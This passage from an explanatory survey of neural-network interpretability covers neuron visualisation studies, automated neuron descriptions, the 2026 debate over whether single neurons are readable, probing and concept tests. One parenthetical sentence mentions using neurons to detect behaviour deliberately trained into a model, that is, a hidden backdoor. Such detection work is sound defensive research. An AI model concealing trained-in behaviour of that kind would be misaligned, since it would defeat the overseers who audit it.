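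One hope was that larger networks would be easier to interpret, because they might have enough units to avoid sharing them among features. The nine networks tested ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. With real photographs as the explanation, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old by then. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all nine networks.

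Even the 80% accuracy overstated how well people understood the units, because the new photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced them with slightly less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it was close to chance. People could recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly but had little idea of how it behaved in general.

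In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give some reasons why synthetic images explain so little. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations almost at will while its behaviour on real images stays practically the same. More importantly for ordinary use, they examined the output units of an unmodified InceptionV1, whose meaning is known, and compared the activations that a synthetic "cat" and real cats produced in earlier layers. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic cat's activations were about as similar to those of real cats as the activations from photographs of unrelated things were, so the synthetic cat excited the "cat" output by a largely different route.

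Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what an inspector can learn from the images that activate a unit least and most. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and she knows one image that produces 0 and one that produces 1. If she guesses ½ for every other image, she is never wrong by more than ½. For neural networks in general, no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another possible unit could have the same two extremes but very different values in between. She cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to 0 or 1. The theorem concerns guarantees, so visualisations may still be a fair guide to many units in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

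### Units compared with learned directions

Random directions are a weak rival, and a better comparison is with directions that a program has learned from the activations. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, made it with 80 units from ResNet-50, another image classifier. For each unit they took the 300 images that excited it most and put the whole layer's activations for them into a matrix A. They then looked for two smaller matrices with no negative entries whose product came as close as possible to A:

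A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each of the ten columns of D is a direction in the layer, and Z records how strongly each one is present. The researchers chose the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. Participants then did much the same task as in Zimmermann's study, for either the unit or the direction. The second experiment was designed to prevent them from succeeding just by noticing that one set of images showed, say, monkeys and the other did not. The third added synthetic images to the photographs.

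| Experiment | Correct for units | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Photographs, with similar subjects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The advantage was larger in deeper layers. Switching off a learned direction also lowered the network's score for its answer more than switching off a unit did, except in the earliest block of layers. But people scored only 5 to 9 percentage points higher with learned directions than with units, and they did much better than chance with both. Colin and colleagues caution that the task measures how alike a set of images looks, which is only a rough proxy for understanding.

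### Descriptions written by a language model

Showing every unit to people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a cost of about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of people. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on further text, and the description's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

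OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. By the most generous measure, about 5,200 neurons (1.7%) counted as interpretable. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 described it badly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. OpenAI also found that the technique worked poorly for larger models.

High scores were not reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each description as a claim that the neuron responds to all text about a concept and to no other text. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. The study also changed the neurons' activations to test whether they carried the concept to the model's output, and found little or no effect. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that directions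 from sparse autoencoders were much easier to describe than neurons. By then, many researchers regarded single neurons as the wrong unit to study.

### What the strongest activations leave out

Most of these methods rely on a unit's strongest activations. Top examples and synthetic images do so by definition, and Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations. These methods can therefore miss what a unit does at weaker activations. An example is the other hidden unit of the three-input network, which computes ReLU(2.47x − 2.74z + 2.74) if its negligible *y* term is left out.

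| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| *x* on, *z* off | 5.21 |
| both off | 2.74 |
| both on | 2.47 |
| *x* off, *z* on | 0 |

An activation of 2.47 is already enough to push the output firmly towards no, so the difference between 2.47 and 5.21 matters much less than the difference between 2.47 and 0. The informative case is therefore the one in which the unit's activation is 0. An inspector who looked only at the top examples would miss this case and label the unit "*x* without *z*".

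O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, found that mid-range activations can expose a spurious cue. They trained a network to distinguish squares, ovals and hearts, using images in which squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version they examined most closely, position matched shape in about 60% of the training images. This bias did not lower the network's accuracy on images without it, so an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

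They then ranked images by the activation of the output unit for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no sign that position mattered. Position did seem to matter in a random sample of six images with activations near zero, where the network favoured neither answer. Three were other shapes on the left, where squares usually were, and two were squares that were not on the left. Position had raised the score of the other shapes and lowered that of the squares, and both effects were visible only in the middle of the range.

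O'Mahony and colleagues retrained the last layer on such undecided cases. This raised accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy from 68.4% to 87.8% in one standard test of spurious cues and from 47.8% to 85.5% in another. They studied only output units, whose intended meaning is known in advance. A hidden unit has no such label, so an inspector would have to work out what it is for before she could tell that a middling activation was suspicious.

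## Are single neurons readable after all?

For several years, evidence from language models strongly suggested that few single neurons were interpretable. In 2023, OpenAI's project found only 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable. That same year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got a 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Both figures appear in Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, thinks that the field misread such evidence and that people can now understand most neurons in modern models. Over the next six weeks, other researchers published measurements that partly support his view, as well as objections to those measurements.

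### Circuits made of neurons

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had already returned to neurons in 2024, when it published automatic descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Some of its researchers then tested neurons as parts of circuits. A circuit is a set of connected units or features that carry out an identifiable computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate which neurons influenced an answer. They report that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so circuits made of neurons need be no larger, without the need to train a second network.

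For subject–verb agreement, the neuron circuits were also about as faithful to the model's own computation as the alternative. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, add that the method found groups of neurons for the intermediate steps of multi-step reasoning questions. But a circuit with few neurons is still unreadable if nobody can tell what each neuron does, and Cammarata's claim is about the individual neurons.

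### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata began with InceptionV1, whose cat-and-car neuron he had helped make famous as a co-author of *Zoom In*. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of his essay by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, adds that fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels produce its most negative responses. The training set contains many cats and dogs, and gradient ascent tended to add whiskers and fur to the synthetic images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron.

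Cammarata also withdrew the one circuit that he and Olah had presented as a case of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If those neurons had encoded the car feature, some later neuron should have recovered it from their combined activity, but he found none that did. The "dog" neurons apparently respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. He says nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

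Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. He retrained the network with later improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training images the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, rather than combining unrelated things. The larger versions divided these categories among several neurons.

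That is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, whose participants did no better at predicting the units of newer and larger image classifiers than those of the original InceptionV1. But the two results measure different things, since a neuron can look easy to interpret even when people can't predict its response to a new photograph. Running Zimmermann's test on the retrained network would show how much of the improvement carries over to prediction. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also supports using combinations of units. It found that in AlexNet, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, though, so Cammarata could reply that it has the same faults.

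In a harsher test, he cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, but broader. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than 雷峰网 suggests. 雷峰网 presents the result as a refutation because superposition should have crammed unrelated features into the ten neurons. But in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when they were rare. When features were common, a network short of space dropped the less important ones. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the theory does not clearly predict overlap in this layer. A fairer test would shrink a late layer, where features are rarer.

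### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and then, as training continues, extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would call its triggers unrelated.

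A short chain of associations can link almost any two things, which weakens this idea. One example in the essay leads from yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli through yellow objects, round objects and dogs in a field of flowers. Such a story proves little if it is constructed after the fact. Watching the neuron during training would test it, by showing whether the offshoots appear in the expected order, each next to something the neuron already detected. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, but a survey of randomly chosen neurons would be better evidence than selected cases.

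His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and they count "poles" rather than neurons. Most current models use a gated MLP block, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, *g* and *u*, and multiplies them after applying a nonlinear function to the first:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*))

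SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. It is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is large and negative, so *g* acts as a gate. When the gate is open, *u* can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative. These are the neuron's two poles, and quite different texts may activate each one.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand an estimated 2–4%. He warns that the first figure depends on how weak an activation still counts. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tools can also make a neuron look less focused than it is. One gave the Titanic neuron some unrelated jobs because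 it examined only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata would prefer not to reduce this to one score, but he included a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

### Measurements on one language model

The technical results promised in the essay appeared in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Each layer also has a shared expert, which processes every token.

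Their first experiment was an ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. In each layer, for each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons of the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, the usual measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations contribute little on average, even in total. It doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the neurons kept differ from token to token. The result partly answers the worry about methods that use only strong activations, at least for this kind of model. Tigges and colleagues put most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile of its activations and below the 3rd.

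However, a small rise in average loss can hide severe damage to a few predictions. Suppose the loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the right token), is 2.0. A rise of 2.9% is then 0.058, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 6% if every token suffers equally. If all the damage fell on one token in twenty, the probability of the right token there would drop to less than a third of what it was. A cue that matters for only a few inputs could therefore depend on weak activations without much effect on the average loss. Sparsity also does not guarantee that a neuron is readable, since a neuron could be strongly active for a handful of tokens that have nothing in common.

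The researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped its strong activations by these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that carried far more causal weight than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare extra mode for tornadoes. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

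AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron's activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
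- **Synthesis.** From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score overstates how accurate the descriptions are, because random text makes an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every state in the Rocky Mountains, since few random passages mention any of them. False alarms are also a problem for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but would also flag 495 of the 9,900 in which it doesn't, so only 16% of the flags would be correct.

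Simulation is more demanding, because the description has to replace the neuron in a working model. The 73% is the share of repairable damage that the descriptions repaired. If only 80% of the damage were repairable, for example, they would have repaired 58% of the total. The score also covers only strong activations, where the researchers found their descriptions most precise. In the synthesis test, text that strongly excites a neuron shows that the description names something that drives it, but the neuron may have other triggers. A description that said only "Colorado" could do very well on all three tests without mentioning tornadoes.

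### What a neuron adds to the output

Labels based on top examples describe what makes a neuron respond. Jasmine Shone, an Anthropic fellow, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic instead studied what a neuron does once it responds. Whatever the text, a neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of one fixed list of numbers, its output vector *w*, to the residual stream.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospels, one of which is John's. In both cases it raises the probability of the token "John". It does so by subtracting *w*, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative. Judged only by the texts that activate it, the neuron is a clear case of polysemanticity, and the automatic description of when it activates does not mention John.

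*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) addresses the first of three standard objections to neurons, that they respond to unrelated things. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one kind of text and a different concept in another, which the 1% figure would not count.

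The second objection is that a model's representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, so a label learned in one layer is no help in the next. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Their third finding concerns facts. It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which seems to support a distributed representation that no single neuron could reveal. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. This resembles what Olah called composition, in which each unit keeps a meaning of its own. An inspector could then read the parts of the fact, though she could not delete it by removing one neuron. (Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model.)

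### How many neurons take part at once?

Even if each neuron has a readable job, a person may have to read a great many of them. The group inneratom-ai (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) repeated the ablation test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within every family of dense models, which have no separate experts, the larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total.

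| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number of neurons in that share grew about 20-fold (36 × 21.5/37.9). Which measure matters depends on the purpose. The share shows how far a model concentrates its work. The number is closer to the burden on an inspector, since 286,000 descriptions for one token are too many to read. But it is an imperfect measure of that burden, because larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes a limit of 2.9% of the loss stricter.

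inneratom-ai also found that the headline figure for Goodfire's model leaves something out. Tigges and colleagues did not touch the shared expert, so all its neurons stayed on. Counting them, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. If one ranks all the active neurons together instead, it needs 12% to stay within the same limit. That is still far fewer than the dense Gemma models need.

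The router may also make neurons look more selective. Expert neurons seemed unusually selective only when the group measured them on the tokens the router had sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model and warns that the result may not apply to it.

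Some computations do use very few neurons. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups that work together on many different prompts. They ran 10 million prompts through the model and scored the influence of every neuron on the predicted next token:

influence = |activation × rate at which log(probability of the predicted token) changes with the activation|

They linked neurons that were often influential on the same prompts, after correcting for neurons that are influential on nearly every prompt, and used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups, or "communities". They then tested each community on new prompts. A community passed if switching it off changed the prediction substantially, and switching off almost all the other neurons in the same layers instead left the prediction nearly unchanged.

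One community consists of six neurons in six layers, and it makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential" with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial". The researchers measured such changes with the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Over prompts that ended in "an", the median divergence was 4.99 without the six neurons. It was 0.053 when the researchers kept them and four others that are active on most kinds of prompt, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers.

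The six neurons seem to contribute redundantly to the same result. Removing any one of them has almost no effect, so someone who tested neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

Other communities handle addition, plural endings and closing brackets. But the search found a community that explained the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of new prompts, and of twelve or more layers for 3.3%. Some of the remaining prompts may involve small groups that the search missed, while others may depend on too many neurons to form a small group. The result supports a moderate view that some familiar language patterns depend on a few neurons, while the rest of the model's work is still unexplained.

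### Compression between the neurons

As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it. Cammarata's cases may therefore remove some of the best-known evidence for superposition without showing that it doesn't occur. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic published two months before Cammarata's essay, still assume that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

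Linda Linsefors suggests that superposition occurs in one part of a transformer and not in another. In Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, she expects models to save space by overlapping their features in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. She gives four reasons:

- Overlap everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
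- A network could correct the errors that overlap causes, but this would probably cost more than it gained.
- VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's parameters into components, finds fewer active components in MLP blocks than there are neurons.

Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the second reason. Each of its 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, for a total of 458,752, and they all read from and write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. Most of their output vectors would therefore have to overlap even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. There is much less pressure to overlap within the MLP block, because each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

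Linsefors limits her claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not have to compress anything. The fourth reason depends on VPD, which would give too low a count if it missed rare components. Language models also seem to store more facts than they have neurons, which is the obvious difficulty for her view. Composition could explain this, because a modest number of readable neurons can combine in an enormous number of ways. The facts that Shone and Dunlap examined are consistent with that explanation.

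If she is right, labelling neurons would be easier than superposition implied, but working out how they affect one another would remain hard. To see whether neuron A influences a later neuron B, one can compare the direction in which A writes to the stream with the directions that B reads. In a crowded stream these may overlap by accident, creating connections that Turner and colleagues call interference weights. Two components that are never active on the same text may appear strongly connected, so someone reading the circuit from the weights would find links that play no useful part.

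### Disputed facts and disputed definitions

The first published reactions came before the technical papers. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models and that the essay misleads the public. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

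Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not directly contradict each other. Cammarata counts the poles whose main function he can name, while Hilton is talking about how much of a model's working anyone can explain. Someone could name the main function of most poles and still be unable to explain how the model works. Potts's complaint was fair in October, when Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis, but it applies less well to the measurements that followed. Those measurements come largely from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks between the company and OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership.

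One factual dispute is whether the descriptions hold for other kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has foreseen, and asks what texts Goodfire used. testingthewaters proposes tests on patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, strange tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts and attempts to make a model misbehave. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with BERT how quickly a convincing label can fail on a new collection of texts. Their "neurons" were a less promising kind of unit, but the same check is straightforward here, and a description that failed it would be wrong by any definition. inneratom-ai has also announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

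Whether a neuron has one job is partly a matter of definition. Cammarata notes that his percentages change depending on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. For the "John" neuron, the answer depends on whether one goes by what activates it or by what it adds. Two groups can also find much the same structure and describe it in opposite terms. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, examined neurons in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and found one in the last layer that responded to semantically unrelated images. For each image that activated a neuron strongly, they multiplied every incoming weight by the activation it acted on, which shows exactly which earlier units were responsible. The images fell into groups driven by different earlier units, so the researchers split the neuron into one subunit per group, with the subunits' activations always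 adding up to the original. They present this as a solution to polysemantic neurons. Tigges and colleagues also group a neuron's activations by the units that drive it, but they present the small number of groups as evidence that neurons are readable.

For the engineer with the knee classifier, it matters little which word is right as long as she sees all the groups, but she could miss a fault if "related" jobs count as one. Suppose a neuron first learned to detect a narrowed joint, a genuine sign of arthritis, and then also came to respond to the hospital's tag because the two often appeared on the same films. Recursive generalization could produce this mixture, since a spurious cue occurs alongside real signs of disease in the training data. An audit might well treat the two jobs as related and record a clean neuron with one main job, even though the response to the tag is the fault she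 is looking for.

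## If information is found in a layer, does the network use it?

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on the hospital's tag can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a whole layer whether a film has the tag. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, whether in one unit or spread over hundreds. But the network's diagnosis may not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden layer and measure the effect on the output, although these experiments can mislead too.

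### What a probe's accuracy means

The most common kind of probe is linear:

probability of a tag = sigmoid(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ + b)

The engineer runs the knee classifier on films that she has labelled as tagged or untagged and records the activations h₁ to hₘ for each. A training program adjusts the *w*s and *b* until the probe's outputs match her labels, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. She then scores the probe on films that were not used to train it. The *w*s also give a direction in the layer that is associated with the tag.

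A probe's high score can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to label names in a text as people, places and so on. It was right for 93.5% of words, but giving every word the most common label would have been right for 86.1%.

A probe may also learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on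 the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Accounting for selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4).

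Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions their underlying assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. A layer that encodes which word is being processed already holds most of the information the control task requires. Measured by control tasks, the study's own probe appeared the least selective of those it compared, although its other tests suggested the opposite.

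A probe can rely on a spurious cue of its own, which a control task would not reveal. In the earlier example of 1,000 knee X-rays, 95% of the arthritic films and 5% of the healthy ones had a tag. A probe trained to detect the tag might respond to arthritis instead. It would still be right on 950 of the 1,000 films, and would do just as well on new films from the same hospital. At a clinic that tags half its patients regardless of disease, it would do no better than chance. The engineer should therefore train and test her probe on films in which the tag and the disease are unrelated.

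### Removing the information

Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses what a probe finds. They worked with BERT, in which each word has a list of 768 activations just before the output:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as whether a word begins a phrase.
2. Remove from the activations every direction that the probe used.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
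4. Pass the altered activations to the model's output step and measure how well it still predicts words.
5. For comparison, remove the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT's predictions were right about 94% of the time. (In this test, it could see the word it had to predict.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After random removal |
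|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad word class | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases far more often than guessing would (59%), yet removing that information did no harm. BERT did appear to use the broad word classes. The dramatic result in the last row is weak evidence, because removing almost any 738 of the 768 directions would have wrecked the model. The effect of removal also depends on the task. When BERT predicted hidden words, its original training task, removing information about phrase starts lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did.

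The removal procedure is imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the comparison for three properties. For two of them, random removal did more damage than the original procedure. This did not happen with two newer removal methods.

A common version of the test takes less computation because it removes only the single direction that the first probe found. Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* why this proves little either way. Suppose the knee classifier's layer stores the tag twice, as (tag, tag), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, tag), from which a new probe can still read the tag perfectly. The diagnosis will change if it depends on the first copy but not if it depends on the second, in which case the engineer may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the tag.

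Jiang tested this on tasks such as counting how deeply brackets are nested, and a new probe recovered its accuracy in every case. When Jiang instead removed directions until no linear probe worked, some representations that had looked irrelevant turned out to matter. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions. This test still covers only information that a linear probe can detect.

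### Testing a concept that the inspector supplies

A probe's direction can also show how the output would respond to a little more of a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this into a method called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter to a network's idea of a zebra, the inspector collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. She trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in some layer and takes the direction *v* that points towards "striped". For each zebra photograph *x*, she then calculates how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved along *v*:

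S(x) = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the result unless the score consistently differs from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks for which the right answer was roughly known. It trained four networks on images with captions such as "cab" or "cucumber" written on them, varying how often the caption was correct. The networks were then tested on images without captions to see whether they depended on the words. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers some relied on it more than others, and the TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. Fifty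 people were instead shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, and they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time.

The score counts only the sign of S(x), so a tag that raises every film's arthritis score very slightly gets a perfect 1, the same as a tag that determines the diagnosis. The direction may also capture more than the inspector intended. For instance, a direction trained on pictures of CEOs ranked pinstripes first among images of stripes. The inspector must also supply the concept, and an engineer who has never thought of hospital tags will not collect pictures of them. She can therefore use TCAV only to test cues she already suspects.

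### The same layer with different reliance

Networks that rely on a spurious cue often represent the real object well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. It correctly classified only 38.4% of the hardest group of test images, in which bird and background conflicted. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy on the harder of the two kinds of bird was 94%.

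They then kept all the hidden layers of such networks and retrained only the last step, which converts the final hidden layer into scores. For this they used a small set of images with equal numbers from every combination of label and cue. (O'Mahony and colleagues later retrained the same step on undecided images.)

| Task | Spurious cue | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
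| Waterbird or landbird | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Does one sentence contradict another? | words like "no" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fell because they reflect the mix of images or texts in the training data, where the cue usually helps. Retraining did not change the network's hidden layers, so a probe on them would give identical results for the versions before and after retraining, even though one relies on the background much more than the other.

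To assemble the balanced set for this repair, someone must already know the cue. The real feature was also hard to recover afterwards in one experiment. Each image combined a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always predicted the answer during training.

### Easy features take up more of a layer

How strongly a layer represents a feature is an unreliable guide to how much the network uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two facts about 32 on/off inputs: an easy one, whether a particular input was on, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

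Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less of the layer than equally difficult features present in half of them, even though the networks got both right.

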